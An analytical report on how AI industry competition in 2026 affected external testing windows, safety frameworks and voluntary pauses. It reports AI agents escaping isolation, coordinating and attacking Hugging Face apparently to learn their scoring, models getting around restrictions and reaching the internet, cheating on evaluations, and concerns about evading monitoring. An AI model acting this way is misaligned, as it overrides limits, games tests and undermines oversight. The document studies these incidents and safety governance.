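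The table shows what testers got for some of the main models of 2026. The times for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's list. The rest come from the testers: METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, and the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Model | Tester | Time | Access |
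|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated in the list |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Not stated in the list |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | METR | Not given | Final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning |
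| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | METR | 10 business days | Model with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | METR | 10 business days | Model through Anthropic's developer interface |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | SecureBio | 15 business days | Several versions, including one without safeguards |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the worst case. The UK institute had three working days to test it, less than a sixth of what the EU code suggests. Ten weeks earlier, the institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments would take too long to develop.

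METR had ten business days for testing in September 2026, which is half of the EU figure but more than the six or seven days it had with o1-preview and GPT-4.5. METR's testing windows did not keep shrinking as competition grew, which suggests that more competition does not always mean less testing. The comparison is rough, because the companies and models differ and many testers never publish how long they had.

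External testing can be useful even when testers have fairly little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. In one test, SecureBio asks a model for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the separate filters for dangerous biology switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio then had a week with the updated launch candidates before it delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. All the versions it tested had the same underlying model, which reduces the old concern that testers are given checkpoints that differ from the released model.

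Concern remains about the testing of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) published its summary on 9 November, but its observations date from 23 September and are of an early snapshot of the model. METR was not rushing to meet a launch, but testing early left Anthropic nearly seven weeks to change the model afterwards.

More testing time would not have solved every problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. METR (2026) also ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it did not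 have enough hard tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Another week with a model helps little when testers have run out of hard tasks, though longer notice could help them write new ones.

Outside testers also depend on the company's cooperation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat its testing as robust oversight. It also said that tests before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade the company's monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to internal systems.

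Some testers have since gained such access. According to METR's *Updates*, its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in a project published in March 2026, and a similar project at OpenAI followed in October. In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. Rivalry clearly limited outside scrutiny here, though because Anthropic withheld evidence rather than because it rushed testing.

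Governments may get more time with models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks but does not require companies to give the US government up to 30 days of access, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. As of October, the White House had not published the resulting framework and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

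### How often the companies release models

A company that releases models more often has less time to test each one, unless it tests several at once. The table shows the number of days from the previous generation to the first main model of each numbered generation, and from that model to the next version. The dates for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 are when METR published its summaries, usually on or near launch day.

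| Company | Model | Released | Days since previous generation | Days until next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | 237 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 97 (GPT-5.1) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 | 53 (GPT-6.1 Terra) |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | – | 133 (Claude 2.1) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 237 | 108 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
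| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 444 | 75 (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 383 | 84 (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | – | 71 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 371 | 104 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 342 | 93 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Google | Gemini 4 | By 28 October 2026 | At most 344 | At least 21 (Carbon to Neon) |

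New generations still come about a year apart. OpenAI took 877 days to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the gap is partly due to naming. GPT-4o was effectively a new generation, and counting it as one splits the gap into 426 and 451 days. OpenAI now follows up each generation much faster than it did in 2023. Anthropic's follow-ups have not sped up since Claude 4, and Google's showed no trend until the autumn of 2026.

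Google then released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). The releases were about 16 days apart on average. The EU's 20 business days take up 28 calendar days, so a single team of outside testers would have to work on two models at once for much of the time to give each the full period.

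A smaller update may not need the full period. Charnock and colleagues thought basic access might be enough for minor changes to an existing model, and OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a separate card. But a small change can do unexpected damage. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update within days and admitted that "we didn't catch this before launch".

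### Competitive pressure or better tools?

Automation partly explains the shorter testing periods. Software can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. Anthropic gave METR 212 benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1, which suggests how much a company can now measure. A few days of testing in 2026 may cover more than several months did in 2023.

Automation is a poor explanation for the short windows given to outside testers, though, because they design their own experiments, and faster software inside OpenAI does not give them more time to do it. Charnock and colleagues noted that longer windows require company staff to spend more time on supervision and could delay the launch. They also pointed out that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the testers end up studying the wrong version. That is a fair technical reason not to start too early, but a company could solve the problem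 by finishing the model and then giving testers more time before release.

So the short testing windows probably come from launch schedules, and one public statement links those schedules to a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several important tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This fits free-riding better than an ordinary product deadline. But Altman did not say that OpenAI would test less, and a company can also bring a launch forward by releasing a model that is already finished.

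In the same month, Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and wrote that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to speed up, Fortune (2025) reported. His view deserves more weight than an outsider's because he had worked at the company. But he was describing the industry in general, and he did not name a test that OpenAI had dropped because of a competitor.

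Competition probably shortened some of OpenAI's testing in 2024 and early 2025. The sources named rivals as a reason, Altman said OpenAI would move launches because of one, and automation does not explain why outside testers had less time. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the cut was due to rivals, eager customers, or a belief that the models were safe. The longer testing windows of late 2026 show that companies can give testers more time in a close race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August to strengthen its security.

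To test the automation account, an investigator would need to compare the same checks, and the problems they caught, across several models. System cards make some of this public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists dozens of evaluations, including work by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo. But companies do not normally publish how many hours each test took, which planned tests they dropped, or how many serious faults they found before and after launch.

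It would also help to know whether a company in a hurry shortens all its tests or only those for faults that customers are unlikely to notice. The GPT-4o case fits free-riding on this point, but the Post's sources were talking about catastrophic risks and had no reason to mention whether OpenAI also rushed its checks for wrong answers.

The best evidence would be records of the launch decisions themselves, but no company has published any for these launches.

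## Have companies weakened their safety commitments because of rivals?

A safety framework is a company's policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Most frameworks use thresholds. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. Frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare versions and read the company's reasons for the changes, which they cannot do with testing schedules.

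Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had since adopted similar ones. Governments encouraged this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

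The Seoul promise has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, but several companies have put one in their own frameworks. With that exception, part of the promise holds only if rivals behave in a stated way.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling" its earlier promises. About ten weeks later, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave it a way to relax some of them. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Before releasing a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, it must also have them during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured,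 or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The clause on rivals applies if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
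- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support this claim.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, but annoy legitimate users just as much. However, safeguards can delay a launch, so OpenAI would also gain commercially from relaxing them.

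Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, after previously promising to release nothing above "medium risk". This slightly overstates the clause, which lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not abandon them. "Critical" also now describes what a model can do, not how dangerous it remains with safeguards in place.

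The condition about overall risk is the weakest of the four. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards creates a 5% yearly chance of a severe attack, and an OpenAI model with relaxed safeguards would add 0.25 percentage points. OpenAI could fairly call that a small increase, but if ten companies reasoned the same way, together they would raise the chance from 5% to 7.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the problem behind free-riding.

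A clause that requires a company to stay more protective than its rival is a better safeguard. Two companies with this clause cannot lead each other to weaken their protections, because neither may go below the other's level. Only a company without the clause can start the weakening, and companies with the clause must still stay above that company's level.

In theory, a conditional commitment can be better than an unconditional one. In the earlier two-company game, B hurries if A promises to be careful whatever happens. If A instead promises to be careful only while B is, B gets 50 by taking care and −4 by hurrying, so it takes care. This works only if A notices B's haste in time and B believes that A will react. OpenAI's clause is a mild version of this threat, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards only part of the way to a careless rival's level.

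OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The company would have to announce any use, and no such announcement is known. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model with Critical capability in cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published while preparing to release the model, justified the release by describing stronger safeguards and did not appeal to a rival's behaviour.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal group of senior staff reviews the safeguards for each release, and OpenAI's framework has it consider "the baseline risk from other deployments". A rival's careless release might therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review. The four conditions do not apply to such a review, and OpenAI would not have to tell anyone that a rival's release had influenced the decision.

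*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review posted soon after the change, praised the framework's clearer structure and its new attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the review concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had hardly specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. On that view, the exception for rivals matters less because the ordinary rules already give OpenAI a lot of discretion.

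### What happened to the rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* gave two causes, neither of which involved a rival relaxing its safeguards. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra seemed to be reaching the Critical threshold.

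In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. It did not do so, and its *Safety overview* (2026) shows that it released Astra on 3 September under the existing framework. The framework also calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, so other Astra work could continue. Whether this honoured the framework depends on whether those new controls counted as the specified safeguards. OpenAI's reading of the rule was generous at best, but it did not blame a competitor for it.

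OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current safeguards. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short. The clause on rivals is presumably still in force, because nothing has replaced the document that contains it.

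In practice, OpenAI's safeguards became stricter while the rewrite of its safety rules was pending. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs. OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company set on free-riding would be unlikely to accept this extra computing demand while its rivals were close behind.

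OpenAI's earlier lack of monitoring is better explained by a mistaken belief that the risk was low than by pressure from rivals. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. His admission is more believable because blaming rivals might have been less embarrassing.

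OpenAI may also have reduced its capacity to apply the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI says the team still exists, so the report is weak evidence either way.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that passed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers understood this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready.

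Anthropic's safety policy always had an exception that let the company loosen its restrictions, and Williams and Freund traced how it changed between versions. In 2023, Anthropic could use it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. The second version, in October 2024, was much less strict. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised in that case to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

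Anthropic changed its exception to cover an ordinary careless competitor, rather than an imminent catastrophe, six months before OpenAI adopted its own clause. Anthropic's trigger was also looser than OpenAI's, because the rival only had to be on track to cross the threshold.

The table is based mainly on the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
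|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and an implied promise to pause, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for insider threats |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; stronger safeguards depend partly on rivals; regular risk reports |
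| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's oversight trust, including over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes weakened the policy without any mention of rivals. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the security standard had to stop. It took effect eight days before Anthropic launched Claude 4, in the same month that the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The timing suggests that a product deadline prompted the change, although Anthropic called it minor. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests, admitting that it had finished one round three days late and saying that more time would prevent rushed work. That is a fair reason, but the longer interval also allows a model to improve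 for longer before anyone checks it.

### Version 3.0 and the collective action problem

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the clearest case of a company changing its promises because of rivals. Anthropic mainly argued that it faced a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all developers do and one company cannot fix it alone. It said that if it stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on, less responsible companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would then lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

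This argument fits the Oxford model better than it may seem. In that model, a team takes more risk the worse it thinks a rival's victory would be, whether because it would lose profits or because the rival has a poor safety record. Even if Anthropic's motive is entirely public-spirited, the result is still less caution than everyone would collectively want. Each company can also believe that it is the responsible one.

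Anthropic also gave reasons that were not about competitors. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It also wrote that governments had been slow to act and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. According to a RAND report, security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

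According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive would exist even without rivals, though a pause would hurt the company more when it has them.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional part includes keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft by state-level attackers has moved to the recommendations. Appendix A of the policy then sets out three conditional commitments:

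- **Anthropic in the lead.** If it has a clear lead over its competitors, Anthropic will hold itself to stronger safeguards.
- **Competitors with strong safety measures.** If competitors adopt strong measures, Anthropic will adopt them as well.
- **General upleveling.** If there is strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the costs are comparable.

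These commitments don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic would then be neither clearly ahead nor competing only with careful rivals, so only the upleveling commitment would apply.

Anthropic's starting point has also changed, as Williams and Freund noted. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others do, or if it is well ahead. The two rules can lead to opposite results in an assurance game, where each side prefers to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful too.

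The two-company game becomes an assurance game if a catastrophe costs each company 120 instead of 100. A company facing a careful rival then gets 50 from care and 48 from haste. Facing a hasty rival, it gets −16 from care and about −11 from haste. If both companies start careful and relax only when the other does, both remain careful. But they remain hasty if both start that way and wait for the other to improve, even though each would prefer the careful outcome. One company has to become careful first to change this, and Anthropic's old policy committed it to doing so.

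In version 3.4, a later update, Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the implied promise because of what its rivals might do, before they had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Changing a rule in advance has some merit, since a company that waits for the crisis will be tempted to write the new rule to suit itself. But it also means the old promise was never tested in the situation Anthropic wrote it for.

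### The dispute over the old promise

Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic had weakened its commitments for the future without lowering any safeguard already in place. Anthropic's policy used to specify safeguards two levels beyond current capabilities and now covers only the next level. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the policy also used to require an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

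On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold but that this was becoming difficult to confirm. Anthropic therefore removed the rule just as it was about to become hard to comply with. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered part of what an affirmative case would, and the new policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months.

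Critics who had relied on the promise to pause felt misled, because they had understood it as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some argued that the promise had been stronger than the company later suggested. Anthropic's defenders can point to the exception, which was there from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the old commitments to pause as "implied" and called the move away from them the biggest change in the policy.

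The critics have the stronger argument about what Anthropic led people to believe. An exception in a footnote does not cancel the impression the main text creates, and Anthropic benefited from its reputation as the company that would stop. But the critics probably overestimate how much the promise would have improved safety. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They preferred that Anthropic change the promise honestly rather than keep it and invoke the exception later, when it would have been tempted to understate the danger its model added.

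Williams and Freund's opinion of the update improved as they studied it, but they still saw a drawback. A company that releases a model after publishing a report calling its risk unacceptable will probably attract less scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than one that breaks a promise to pause. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises and ignore the new reports. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this adds no commitment because every company is free to do so.

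### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has made an exception for rivals. In its February 2025 framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google did this a year before Anthropic separated its own promises from its recommendations, and it didn't attach a list of conditions like OpenAI's.

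Meta's framework, also from February 2025, took rivals into account less obviously. Meta would treat a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the danger. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model would arguably no longer "uniquely" enable the catastrophe. The standard could therefore weaken without Meta revising the framework or announcing a change.

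xAI had a problem with deadlines. It published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a finished version within three months, but the finished version appeared only in August 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a comparable framework by the end of 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed and had no such framework either. They had no promise to weaken, so a count of weakened promises makes them look better than they should.

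The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a rough comparison of companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. The companies with the best models at the time also had the best grades. This may be because companies that are behind take more risks to catch up, or because leading companies have more money for safety work and more regulators watching them.

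Companies have strengthened safety commitments as well as weakened them. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Both companies were competing for the same customers, so competition alone does not explain their opposite choices.

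### Are rivals the reason or the excuse?

If companies are free-riding, we would expect them to name rivals when they relax a commitment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did. This is less likely under the other explanations. A company that was only trying to meet a product deadline would not need a clause about other developers, and having faster automated tests is no reason to drop a promise to pause. The explanation that companies sincerely believe the risk is low does not fit Anthropic well, because it wrote at length about dangers that it could not control alone.

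But a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons may also blame careless competitors, because that sounds better than admitting its promises had become inconvenient. In the earlier example, a text naming rivals favoured free-riding by 6 to 1, or by only 2 to 1 if companies often use rivals as an excuse. The lower figure seems closer for public policy documents, because companies write them partly to defend themselves. It would raise a 50% belief in free-riding to 67%.

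Some details make it less likely that competition was purely an excuse. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not arisen, though claiming that rivals had already forced it to act would have been a more convincing excuse. It also promised to match rivals' better safeguards at comparable cost, which it had no need to do if it only wanted freedom from its commitments. But Anthropic dropped the entry-level research threshold just as its models approached it, which would have suited the company with or without rivals.

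Support for common rules is a better test, because a free-riding company should want rules that bind everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among companies, alongside government measures, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Anthropic called effective government involvement "both necessary and achievable". These statements pass the test, though they are easy to make. Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic had done less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning required. If a company believes that only common rules can solve its problem, it should lobby for them about as hard as it works on its next model.

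The frameworks are good evidence that fear of rivals has made companies promise less on safety, but much weaker evidence that it has made them do less. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it rewrote its policy, and OpenAI added safeguards in 2026 and is not known to have used its clause. The harder test will come when a competitor releases a model with Critical capability and poor safeguards, because OpenAI would then have to announce any reduction in its own safeguards and show that it was still more careful than the competitor.

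## Why have some companies slowed down on their own?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work for safety reasons, although no law required it and no rival had agreed to do the same. A simple free-riding model does not predict this, because in the two-company game a company does worst when it is careful while its rival hurries.

### OpenAI's pauses

The best-known slowdown followed a July 2026 break-in, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated were communicating on a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

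*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also escaped from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had changed how the companies thought about building larger models safely.

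In early August OpenAI also found that its next model, Astra, might reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Staff said at a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. It said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

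The new monitoring's 20% overhead applies only to the computing it covers, so it takes up a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing. The monitoring can also interrupt work, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the job if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. However, OpenAI had already stopped its staff from using a model built for long tasks because the model kept finding ways around restrictions, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July. OpenAI restored limited staff access after adding new safeguards.

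OpenAI reported a third pause, from 20 September to 1 October, during which it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause was slightly shorter than the August one but covered more of the company's work.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August. It said its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

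On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. The start moved from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said the decision was not prompted by a safety incident or a credible suspicion of one.

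As a second measure, whenever Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic calls this an experiment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

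| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late July | OpenAI | Staff use of a model for long tasks | The model got around restrictions |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
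| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |

OpenAI stopped each time after one of its models had misbehaved or proved more dangerous than expected. Even a selfish company might do that, since it is roughly what any manufacturer does with a faulty machine. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's delay is harder to reconcile with free-riding.

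### What the companies want everyone to do

Both companies say they would slow down more if their rivals did too. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a group of misaligned models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

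Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

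In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned some of this into proposals for a law. He asked for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to pace the most advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, explained the last proposal as blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build it first.

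Amodei also described how one careful company can influence others. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, being careful helps a company recruit, a benefit that the two-company game leaves out. The evidence is his own recollection, and job candidates have a reason to praise the practices of the company that is hiring them.

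OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while praising competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported its two main principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI argued that careful companies would fall behind without such limits, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

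Constantin noted that OpenAI's proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a first proposal, but a limit without a specific number or anyone to enforce it would not have stopped any model so far.

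OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score. The disagreement matters because a company can't trust a rival to stay under a limit that the rival can pass without anyone noticing.

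### When care pays only if the rival is careful

The companies' position makes more sense in the assurance game, the version of the two-company game in which a catastrophe lowers each company's payoff by 120 instead of 100. A's payoff again comes first.

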